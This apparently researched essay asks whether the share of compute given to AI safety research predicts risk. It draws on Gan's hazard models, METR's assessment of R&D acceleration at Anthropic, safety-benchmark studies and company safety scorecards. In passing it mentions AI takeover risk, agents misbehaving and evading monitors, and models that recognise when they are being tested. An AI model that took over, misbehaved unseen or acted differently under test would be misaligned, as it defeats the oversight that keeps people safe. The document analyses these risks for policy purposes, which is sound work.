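Doubling the share of chips used for safety research from 5% to 10% raises the second half of learning by 41%, so total learning rises by about a fifth. Moving every chip to safety research multiplies the share by 20 but learning by only 2.74.

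| Share of compute for safety | Learning, relative to a 5% share | Months to halve the hazard at a given capability |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 8.0 |
| 10% | 1.21 | 6.7 |
| 25% | 1.62 | 5.0 |
| 100% | 2.74 | 2.9 |

These returns depend heavily on the assumption that half of learning needs no compute. If all learning needed compute, doubling the share would increase learning by 41%. If nine tenths of learning needed none, a case Gan tests, the increase would be 4%.

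Capability research is also less sensitive to its share when compute is growing. With a fixed stock of chips, halving the share from 50% to 25% would lengthen the 18 months to 25.5. With growing compute, the slower lab has more chips by the time it reaches the later stages, so it finishes in 22.1 months, a delay of 4.1 months.

The probability of catastrophe at full speed is 75%. In every plan below except the last, customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months. The last plan applies Gan's equations to a different allocation.

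| Plan | Safety share | Capability share | Length in months | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant share | 14.8% | 50% | 18 | 58% |
| Customers pay, two stages | 25.8%, then 5% | 50% | 18 | 52% |
| Customers pay, twelve stages | Over a third, falling to 5% | 50% | 18 | 51% |
| Less capability research | 5% | 16.9% | 24.6 | About 60% |

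The ratio of safety to capability compute predicts risk well when comparing the second and last plans. Both have a ratio of about 1 to 3.4, and they end with nearly the same risk. One lab learns faster, but the other has longer to learn, so both finish with about the same safety knowledge. The slower lab's risk is two points higher because it spends more time with dangerous models in use.

Safety's share of total compute is a worse guide to the difference between the second and third plans. The two-stage plan gives safety about a quarter of the compute for the first 12 months, then 5%. Because the lab has far more chips in the last six months, safety research gets about 14.1% of the total, slightly less than under the constant plan. The probability of catastrophe is still 5.5 points lower, because knowledge gained early protects people from every later model. Customers also lose less when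 the lab takes compute from them early, since the models they are using then are weaker and the lab has fewer chips to take.

The effect of a larger safety share also depends on where the extra compute comes from. Starting from the constant 14.8% plan, Gan finds that a small increase in the safety share reduces hazard 25% more if the chips come from capability research than if they come from customers, because slowing capability research gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models. If the lab could give customers all its spare chips once capability research finished, the delay would be a greater loss than taking the compute from customers now. If customers couldn't use the spare chips, the lab should take compute from both.

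At the baseline service budget, the answer also changes once capability research uses more than about 64% of the lab's compute. According to Anthropic's accounts for the first half of 2026, at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at Anthropic should come from slowing capability work, though the 73% also includes serving free users and some safety research.

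### Where the risk figures come from

The 75% is a judgement that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026). The forecasters imagined a panel of assessors who put the risk of irreversible AI takeover during the 18-month period at 75%, or about 40% if the government capped each company's risk. They gave these numbers "for the sake of example" and said they were highly uncertain about the speed of AI progress and the difficulty of alignment.

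Gan uses the two percentages to calculate how productive safety research is. The calculation treats the 40% as the result of a 12-month pause at the start, with safety research continuing at its usual share and compute held constant. For the pause to lower the risk that much, a month of safety research must remove 8.3% of all later hazard, which gives σ. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore can't be evidence that safety research works, because Gan chose its productivity to match someone's belief about how well it works.

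The starting risk matters less than the productivity of safety research. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed were 25%, the twelve-stage plan would lower it to 14%, and if it were 5%, to 2.6%. In both cases the plan removes just under half of the total hazard. If the 12-month pause had left a risk of 30% instead of 40%, that would imply more productive safety research, and the same plan would lower the risk from 75% to 43%. If the pause had left 50%, the plan would lower the risk to 58%.

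The same allocation can also have very different results depending on safety productivity. The AI Futures Project suggests that the government could require companies to use at least 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. In Gan's version of this rule, safety research gets 25% and capability research 7.7%, a ratio of more than 3 to 1. The 18 months lengthen to 30. The next table shows the remaining risk, assuming a 75% risk at full speed in every row.

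| Productivity of safety research, relative to the baseline | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 0.25 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 40% |
| 1 | 16% |
| 1.5 | 7% |

If safety research achieves nothing, the rule makes catastrophe more likely, because the lab spends longer at every level of capability. Even if a company reported the ratio in this table accurately, an outsider would still not know whether the risk was 7% or 80%.

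### When the research happens

Gan and the AI Futures Project disagree about when to do safety work. Gan's twelve-stage plan puts most of it at the beginning. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum safety share of perhaps 5% and raise it to something like 25% after auditors had learned to stop companies from using that share for capability research. It also objects that fixed compute shares slow progress mostly at low levels of capability. It would rather have the extra time later, when the risks are higher and more capable AI systems can help with alignment.

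In the baseline, Gan rules out this last benefit by keeping σ constant, so it isn't surprising that early work does better. Gan tests this assumption in a second paper by modelling a 12-month pause in which the capability compute goes to safety research. In the baseline, the best time for the pause is at the start, when it lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. The start is still the best time if σ triples over the period. If σ triples and half of the early knowledge also stops applying to the final models, the best time to start the pause is after about nine months. Waiting until then leaves a risk of 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause.

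A gain of three points is small, and a regulator who delays a pause until the most helpful models arrive could easily wait too long. The full-speed lab passes the midpoint of its capability scale only in the last three months, when three quarters of the danger occurs.

### A limit on monthly risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* also shows how the required work can set a minimum time that no compute share can get around. Suppose a regulator promises that the hazard will never exceed 0.0492 a month, and that no level of capability will arrive more than a year late. (The year comes from an AI Futures Project estimate of how long a foreign rival would need to catch up.) The calculation has four steps:

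1. Without any safety knowledge, merely having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, catastrophe would come after about 11 days on average. This is 57 times the limit.
2. Cutting the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings, since 2^5.8 is roughly 57.
3. With all the lab's compute in safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months. The work therefore takes at least 17.2 months. At the usual 5% share it would take about 47.
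4. The lab has at most 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the year of delay. If safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 57%, as productive as in the baseline, no allocation could keep both promises.

Passing this test isn't enough, because a lab with all its compute in safety research would never build the final model. Gan therefore proposes a plan in which the lab puts all its compute into safety for only the first year. Its compute quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original capability schedule with 12.5% of its chips instead of 50%, and use the other 87.5% for safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the baseline. Between 57% and 69%, Gan's results don't show whether any plan would work.

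At 69% productivity the plan leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, and at full baseline productivity it leaves 2%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and so lose 13% of the value of five years of services. If the regulator were sure that productivity was at least at the baseline, the lab could learn for only 7.5 months and then give customers 39% of its compute. Customers would then lose 4.1% of the five-year value, and the probability of catastrophe would be 8%.

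After the first year of the original plan, safety research has seven times as much compute as capability research, yet capabilities are advancing exactly as fast as they would have from the same starting point at full speed. Someone who saw only the ratio would probably conclude that the lab had drastically slowed its capability work.

### Whether the share or the amount counts

In Gan's equations, capability research depends on the number of chips it uses (xK), while safety learning depends on the fraction of the lab's chips it uses (s). If a lab doubles its compute without changing how it divides its chips, capability research speeds up by 41% and safety learning doesn't speed up.

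This assumption makes a ratio matter almost by definition. The second equation leaves out the number of safety chips, so compute can affect learning only through the fraction used for safety. A fixed quantity of compute, such as OpenAI's Superalignment pledge, would therefore have less effect as the lab's total compute grows. Chips that make up 5% of the lab's compute at the start would make up about 0.6% after 18 months, and safety learning would fall to 68% of its original rate.

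The fraction is a share of all compute, though, including what customers use. Moving chips from capability research to customers raises the ratio of safety to capability compute, but it only gives safety researchers more time and doesn't help them learn any faster.

Gan also tests the alternative, in which the compute-using half of safety learning rises with the square root of the number of chips:

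y = 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s / 5%) × √(K / K₀)

Here K₀ is the lab's compute at the start. After 18 months the lab has eight times as many chips, so a constant 5% share produces nearly twice as much learning per month as at the start. If each model is as dangerous as before, the same shares give a 59% probability of catastrophe at full speed instead of 75%. With a constant 14.5% safety share, where the extra compute is taken from serving customers, the probability is 35% instead of 58%. The minimum time needed to reduce the hazard 57-fold falls from 17.2 months to about 12.5.

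Under this alternative, two labs with the same ratio can learn at quite different rates, and a small share of a large lab's compute can produce more learning than a large share of a small lab's. Part of the case for doing safety work early disappears, because safety work done later no longer needs many more chips to make up the same share. Starting early still helps, because knowledge gained sooner protects against more of the later danger.

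Gan's baseline is probably more realistic if safety experiments need models about as large as the newest ones. If small models are enough, the number of chips is probably the better measure. Testing frontier models for deception seems to need the large models, while small ones may be enough for developing a new way to look inside a network.

### When companies choose the share

The lab in Gan's model does whatever the regulator decides. In a race, companies choose their own allocations, and a low safety share can result from competition as well as cause risk. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies competing to build AGI, a system that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people. Each company divides scarce resources between speed, which improves its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the risk of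 doom but slows the company down.

When a fixed pool of resources is spread over more companies, a smaller share goes to safety and a larger share to speed, and both total speed and risk increase. People who worry about a low safety share would expect this result. A regulator could raise the share through mergers, or by helping companies make binding commitments, without dictating how many chips each company gives to safety.

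The risk from AGI depends on how much companies have to spend as well as on the share they give to safety. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but raises the risk on one side of a critical market size and lowers it on the other. If only the share mattered, AGI could come sooner only through a shift of resources from safety to speed, which would always raise the risk.

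Compute prices could have a similar effect. Gan cites a 2023 model by Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, in which racing developers buy compute and split it between safety and performance. Suppose performance is proportional to compute and safety to its square root. If prices fall so that every developer can buy four times as much compute, and each keeps the same ratio of safety to performance spending, performance quadruples but safety only doubles. Whether the result is safer depends on how much more safety a system with four times the performance needs.

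## Whether measured inputs have tracked measured progress

Gan's figure for the productivity of safety research comes from forecasters' judgements. Testing the ratio argument on real data would require input figures that count the same things in both fields, a measure of output for each field, and a ratio that varies. If alignment always got one sixteenth of the compute, even perfect records of both fields' progress couldn't show whether the ratio mattered, because any other lasting difference between the fields would explain their relative progress equally well.

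The variation also has to be large compared with the measurement errors. Suppose the ratio of alignment to capability compute improves from 1:16 to 1:12. Alignment speeds up relative to capabilities by 33% if progress is proportional to compute, and by 15% under the square-root rule. To tell the two rules apart, researchers would have to measure relative speed to within a few percent. Economists still disagree about what decades of data on other kinds of research show.

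### Research spending and results outside AI

American growth fitted Romer's prediction that more research labour means faster growth until the mid-1980s, but not afterwards, according to Knott and Vinokurova (2021) in *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms' R&D Productivity*. Research labour grew 2.5-fold while the economy's growth rate at best held steady, and they estimate that growth per unit of research labour has fallen 65% since 1985. A growth forecast based on research inputs in 1985 would have been badly wrong, even though the prediction had fitted well until then.

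One explanation for falling research productivity is "fishing out", meaning that each discovery leaves fewer to make. Klüppel and Knott (2023), in *Are ideas being fished out?*, tested this on American firms and found instead that firms produced more new knowledge when the existing stock was larger. The highest research productivity of any firm also rose over time. Yet productivity in general kept falling after they accounted for knowledge and research labour, so something else must explain at least part of the decline.

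In the growth formula, the new knowledge produced in a year is g × S, or θ L^λ S^(1−β), which rises with S whenever β is below 1. Their test therefore bears only on whether β is below 1. If the formula applies to firms, the finding conflicts with Jones's β of about 3 for the American economy but is compatible with his 0.2 for computer chips, where each further percentage gain still gets harder.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) separates the step from research to ideas from the step from ideas to growth, which most earlier work had combined. It links census records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021 to the patents those firms received. As in earlier studies, research spending tripled while growth in sales per worker stayed roughly flat. By that measure, research productivity fell by about two thirds.

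When they counted patents instead, productivity rose. Firms as a whole obtained more patents per inflation-adjusted research dollar in 2017 than in 1977. The opposite was true of companies listed on the stock market, which many earlier studies had relied on, but even these companies produced more citations and more breakthrough patents per dollar. Within a given firm, 1% more research spending went with 0.26% more patents at the start of the period and 0.48% more by 2016. Doubling a firm's research budget would then go with about 20% more patents in the early years and 39% more in the later ones. (Fort and colleagues don't treat these estimates as causal, since firms may spend more when they already expect good results.)

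Patents cover only some of a firm's ideas. The link between a firm's patents and its later growth was strongest in the most recent years, whereas it should have weakened if firms were now patenting worse ideas. Fort and colleagues conclude that something else held growth back after 2002, possibly that firms benefited less from each other's ideas. Similarly, alignment researchers might publish more good work each year without AI systems becoming safer, because companies didn't use it.

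Totals can also mislead when a field broadens. The OECD points out that an economy may add new industries while research spending in each one stays the same. Total spending then rises without speeding up growth in any industry, so research looks less productive even though nothing has changed within each industry. If alignment researchers open a new subfield for each new kind of model, total headcount could likewise rise without speeding up progress in any subfield.

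The OECD also reports that research productivity has declined by 5.2% a year in Germany and 23.8% in China. To keep growth constant, research effort would have to increase by about 5% a year in Germany and 31% in China. Two countries whose research inputs are equal and growing at the same rate could therefore soon have very different results.

Medical research allows a better comparison between fields because US funding rules create partly accidental differences in funding. Expert committees at the National Institutes of Health score grant applications, and separate institutes, mostly organised by disease, then fund the best-scoring ones until their money runs out. An application on one disease can therefore get funding when an equally good one on another doesn't. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues used these differences in *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (2019) and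 found that an extra $10 million for an area of research led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies.

This is good evidence that funding increases research output, but output here means patents rather than longer lives. The figure is also an average across research areas. It wouldn't justify expecting a disease with sixteen times the funding to see sixteen times the progress, especially since Bloom and colleagues found that the rate at which research gets harder varies a lot between fields.

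### What METR measured at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the closest thing to an outside measurement of capability progress inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about fifteen interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work. The evaluators saw benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and records of training compute, staff numbers and AI use. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that they neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

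METR's main output measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one scale. After October 2025, scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other analyses of the same data, such as those using different assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty, gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and METR said most of them fitted about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have looked slower than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. Most of the team settled on roughly a doubling for well-specified tasks, but said 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them.

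Public scores show why the range is so wide. Epoch AI's index gives the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130.0 and the October version 134.3, with a range of about 130 to 139 that just includes the older version's score. A trend line through many models is more reliable than a comparison of two, but its slope still depends on which models the analyst includes. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate of about 1.7 to 1.9. An analyst using only public models could reasonably have seen a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no lasting change in pace.

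METR found evidence other than benchmarks most informative, but Anthropic redacted most of it. The agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and the company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that might speed up other developers. METR could say where a redaction mattered but not what it covered, and it added that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Outsiders can therefore examine the published 1.9 but have to take the rest of the case on trust.

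Small differences in the estimated speedup can matter for policy. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR calculated from figures in the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

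Suppose alignment had kept its old pace during that year. Its speed relative to capabilities would have fallen to 91% of its earlier value if capabilities progress truly accelerated by a factor of 1.1, and to 34% if the factor was 2.9. The error in measuring capabilities progress alone is far larger than the effect of most changes in a research ratio, and alignment progress is measured less well.

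### Which input sped up

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to implement, but now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

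In informal polls, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, finds it consistent with a doubling of the overall rate of progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) Better algorithms are only one source of progress, so to double the overall rate they would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experimental compute matter about equally, each researcher would then have to work four to nine times as fast. Faster progress also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that sustaining the doubled rate now requires researchers to work about ten times as fast.

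Cotra assumes the human workforce has kept growing at roughly its old rate. If so, a count of researchers would have left out most of the increase in capability input, and anyone predicting progress from that count would have expected no acceleration.

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that Cotra and METR give AI too much credit for the acceleration. When researchers can write experiments faster, a company has good reason to give them more chips to run the experiments on. This research compute is separate from the training compute that METR ruled out, which is used to build the models. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI doubles researchers' productivity and the company also doubles its research compute, software progress doubles, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain. Applying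 that share to METR's 80% attributes 44% of the acceleration to AI.

The result depends on how much research compute Anthropic added. If AI made its researchers four times as productive and research compute stayed on its earlier trend, AI's share would be 80%. With the same productivity gain, the share would be 57% if research compute doubled relative to that trend, and 44% if it quadrupled. It would fall below half if compute grew more than about 2.8-fold relative to the trend. Tadepalli infers the growth from Anthropic's incentives, but chips may have been too scarce or too valuable elsewhere for the company to add as much compute as those incentives suggest. Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing its monthly research compute since early 2024.

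The phrase "due to AI" is also ambiguous. If Anthropic bought chips because AI had made experiments easy to write, the extra compute is also a result of AI. But Tadepalli's way of dividing the credit is more useful for deciding whether a limit on research compute would slow progress, because the progress depended on the chips, whatever the reason for buying them. A research ratio based on compute would have counted the extra chips but not the researchers' extra speed, while one based on headcount would have counted neither.

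A rival explanation puts more weight on a change of method. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* points out that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced models that reason at length before answering. The pace of Anthropic's models also roughly doubled, but not until late 2025. Each company sped up once, but the industry's leading edge did not speed up twice. Perhaps Anthropic sped up because it later adopted the same large-scale reinforcement learning as OpenAI. That would be a rise in θ in the growth formula, and no count of staff, chips or agents would have predicted it.

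This explanation may be partly right, since METR accepts that other factors mattered in late 2025. But a one-off change of method should produce only a temporary gain unless researchers keep finding ways to extend it, and METR thinks AI now explains most of the faster pace. Its main reasons are in the redacted material.

### A different answer from Google DeepMind

AI assistance alone does not seem to be enough to double the pace of progress, since at least one other company that uses it heavily has reported no significant speedup. In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that it had found no significant acceleration in its AI progress and its internal capability index had risen steadily. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. DeepMind's Gemini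 4 Argon model scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

In a later interview, published on 29 November, however, senior company executive Koray Kavukcuoglu named recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, as a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The two statements can both be true if AI has replaced other sources of progress without raising the total, or if the change came after the October analysis. They could also differ because one is based on a measured index and the other on an executive's impression.

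DeepMind's report is evidence against any simple rule for predicting progress from AI-written code. It is weaker evidence that AI assistance had no effect, because without that assistance, DeepMind's progress might have slowed as ideas became harder to find. Each company also built its own version of a capability index, so the difference between a flat trend at one and a rising trend at the other may partly come from different benchmarks.

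Economists also lack a settled measure of what capability research has produced. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that estimates of software progress could change by nearly a factor of ten if some of their statistical assumptions were relaxed. Better training data may account for most of this progress. If so, a count of research scientists leaves out many of the people responsible, including those who write and check the data.

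### Why alignment has no agreed unit of output

Capability researchers at least agree that a model should solve more problems at lower cost. Alignment researchers could measure progress by the number of papers, scores on safety tests, the number of serious incidents or the chance of a disaster, and each can change without the others.

Test scores look the most promising, because anyone can run the same test on many models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren, Basart and colleagues checked whether safety benchmark scores measure anything separate from capability. They combined the results of standard capability benchmarks into one general capability score for each of dozens of language models, then calculated how closely each safety benchmark correlated with that score.

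Many safety benchmarks, including a popular test of truthfulness and one of moral judgement, correlated strongly with general capability and with training compute. A company that trained a larger model would normally score better on them without doing any new alignment research. Other tests, including some for social bias, correlated much less. More capable models usually did worse on tests for knowledge useful in building weapons, because a safe model is supposed to lack that knowledge.

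Researchers could report fast or slow progress on the same property depending on small choices in scoring. For example, a model is well calibrated if it is right about 70% of the time when it assigns 70% confidence to its answers. One common calibration score also rewards accuracy, so it rises strongly with capability, while a score that measures only the mismatch between confidence and accuracy does not.

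An improvement can still be valuable when the correlation is strong. If larger models really do tell fewer falsehoods, users benefit whichever kind of research caused it. The correlation matters when someone uses the score to measure the output of alignment research, because capability research has produced part of the score and the ratio is supposed to compare the two. A weak correlation isn't enough to make a measure good, since a test with random answers would correlate with nothing.

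Hendrycks and Mazeika suggest subtracting the gain expected from capability. This helps when researchers can compare methods on the same model, but it works less well for a whole field over several years. Alignment methods and capabilities have both improved over time, so fitting a line to successive models would misattribute gains from alignment work to capability. Some alignment work, such as training on human feedback, also made models more useful, so the subtraction would remove part of its benefit.

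Newer tests of how AI agents behave, such as *AM-Bench*, haven't removed the difficulty, and models that recognise a test add another error.

Counting incidents in real use avoids the artificial setting, but the count depends on how hard people look. Suppose a company's agents seriously misbehave 100 times a month and its monitors catch 20 of the cases. If alignment research halves the misbehaviour and better monitoring catches 80% of the remaining cases, the company records 40 incidents instead of 20. An outsider would see the count double even though both alignment and monitoring had improved.

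The measure closest to what people care about is the chance of catastrophe. Gan writes that nobody has measured the productivity of safety research "in units of hazard". In Gan's model, one unit of output could be a halving of the monthly risk. There is no practical way to observe such a halving directly. The chance of three years without a catastrophe would be 48% if the monthly risk were 2%, and 70% if research had halved it to 1%. Three years without a catastrophe would therefore be only weak evidence that the research had worked, and a catastrophe would come too late to be useful as data.

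Amodei thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with those of a few years ago. Gan accepts this as a reason for optimism, but not as a quantitative estimate a regulator could rely on. More experiments per researcher would support Amodei's claim if achievement were measured by the number of experiments, but applying the claim to risk reduction would also require showing how much risk each experiment removes.

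### Whether companies can be compared

Differences between companies might provide the variation that a single company's records lack. Researchers would need each company's safety and capability inputs, counted by the same rules, and its models' scores on the same alignment tests. They could then check whether companies with higher ratios of safety to capability inputs made faster progress on alignment.

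Few companies publish their research inputs. Anthropic's 6% compute share covers one week, and OpenAI's 77% rise in safety and alignment workweeks has no matching figure for how much safer its systems became. There are also few companies to compare. With nine, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, and with only the three leading ones it would have to exceed 0.99. Companies with high ratios may also differ in other ways, such as how cautious their leaders are and which customers they serve.

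Spillovers also make the comparison harder. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Poorer companies can partly catch up by distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers. This transfers some of the stronger model's good behaviour as well as its skill, so a company with almost no alignment staff could do well on an alignment test because of research someone else funded.

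The best-known scorecard is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Its Summer 2026 edition grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts read evidence collected up to 3 June, including survey answers from five of the companies, and graded each area from A to F using their own weights. Anthropic came first with an average of 2.66 out of 4.3, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01.

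The index mainly measures whether companies behave responsibly and disclose what they do. It covers whistleblower protection, company structure, privacy, watermarking, military work and positions on regulation. These can matter a great deal for safety, but a company could raise its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy, or lower it by signing a military contract, without any change in what its researchers know about alignment.

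The area closest to alignment research is existential safety, where no company got above a D+ and six of the nine got an F. Its four indicators cover company strategy, internal monitoring and control, technical safety research, and support for outside researchers. These mix inputs, plans and safeguards with research results. Using the grades to test whether inputs predict outputs would be partly circular, because a company can earn a better grade for funding more safety research.

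Some of the index's indicators use measured results, including four sets of safety benchmarks in the section on current harms. The *Safetywashing* results suggest checking how closely each benchmark set follows general capability before treating it as evidence of alignment progress. The index keeps individual experts' grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether a small change in a company's average reflects broad agreement or one reviewer's change of mind.

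Grades don't always rise with research effort. OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in the winter edition to C in the summer, in a year when its safety and alignment workweeks rose sharply. The periods overlap only partly, and the reviewers judged much besides research, so this isn't evidence that the extra work failed. The grades didn't follow Finke's count of publications either. Safety's share of publications was falling at Anthropic, whose grade stayed at C+, and rising at OpenAI, whose grade fell.

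A single company could run a much better test. It could invite its safety teams to propose more experiments than it has chips for, set aside the clearly best and worst proposals, and allocate compute among the rest by lottery. A year later, reviewers who didn't know which teams had won could judge the results. The lottery would deliberately create the kind of chance variation that arose by accident in American medical funding, and the results would give a first estimate of what extra compute adds to alignment research. The test would work best for experiments with results that reviewers can agree on, and would probably be of little use for theory.
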